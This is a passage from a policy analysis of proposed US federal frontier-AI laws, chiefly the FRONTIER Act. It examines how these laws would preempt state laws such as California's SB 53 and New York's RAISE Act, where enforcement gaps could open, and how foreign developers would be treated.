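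The Great American AI Act draft of June 4 offered more in return for blocking state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that such broad preemption made it harmful overall. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting that replaced only the state rules on the same subjects.

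The FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. Its sponsors list SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own AI purchases.

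The three areas don't include a duty to make a model safe. Read literally, the bill would block New York from requiring a developer to publish its safety plan, but not from reviving the RAISE bill's original ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. However, New York couldn't require an outside audit to check whether a developer had obeyed the ban. A developer would also argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system, and a court might agree. Congress should say clearly whether states keep this power.

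SB 53's protection against retaliation would probably survive, since the bill displaces rules about what a developer discloses, not what its employees report. However, some of the protected reports concern violations of SB 53 itself, and California could no longer enforce most of the duties SB 53 imposes.

The timing is a more immediate problem. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would apparently begin the day the president signed the bill. Developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. During those months, California couldn't enforce its own versions of these requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned of the same gap in OpenAI's federal proposal, which would displace state laws before federal evaluation methods or certified assessors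 exist.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption would also be permanent, whereas the earlier draft's would have ended after three years. The bill has no provision to restore state laws if a court strikes down the federal duties or the Under Secretary never hires anyone to enforce them.

### One national rule or several

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". He says experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* makes a similar complaint about state AI laws in general. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier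 cited Hamilton and Madison to argue that threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a matter for the national government.

The argument about national security is persuasive. Illinois can't read classified intelligence about a foreign weapons program, and a catastrophe caused by a California company would also affect other states. The argument about cost is weaker for frontier developers now, because California, New York and Illinois copied so much from one another. It would be stronger if California put auditors inside companies and another state required a different kind of audit.

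Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more demanding and wants government standards with mandatory penalties in place before any preemption. Federal law would then displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress has taken over, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

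Deciding whether a federal law is "at least as strong" can be difficult. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 on incident reports, outside assessment and emergency powers, but weaker on whistleblowers and false statements. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal bill penalizes false statements only in certain documents, such as the report on each model, a large developer's registration, and the report a very large developer files after an outside assessment. Someone who cares most about adequate safeguards would probably accept this trade-off, but someone who doubts that Commerce will use its powers might reasonably prefer the weaker law that California already enforces.

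Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a more demanding framework on October 7. NIST would write measurable safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and outside experts would keep testing models afterward. Developers would have to report incidents such as unsafe self-improvement, and open models would have their own standards.

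The framework is not yet a bill. A committee aide told Roll Call that it could include civil or criminal penalties, with the details left to later negotiations (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Its six principles don't mention preemption, which is the main thing Republicans want in exchange. Cantwell was not part of the talks on a separate draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan reports that this draft would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

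A fairly simple compromise could let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty had taken effect and an official had certified that the responsible agency had the staff to enforce it. If the agency later stopped working, the state duty would return. Developers would never face two versions of the same duty, and enforcement would not depend on a federal office that might never open.

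### Developers and models in other countries

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be much harder. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. American officials could also pressure local cloud providers and resellers, if Congress gave them that power.

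None of this applies to a model that a foreign company uses only inside its own country, even if an attack with that model would harm Americans. The Great American AI Act draft directed NIST and the Energy Department to seek coalitions with allied governments on technical standards, but the FRONTIER Act omits that section. Allies could adopt common standards fairly easily. An agreement that also bound China would need a way for each side to check on the other's developers, and no American or European frontier AI law provides one.
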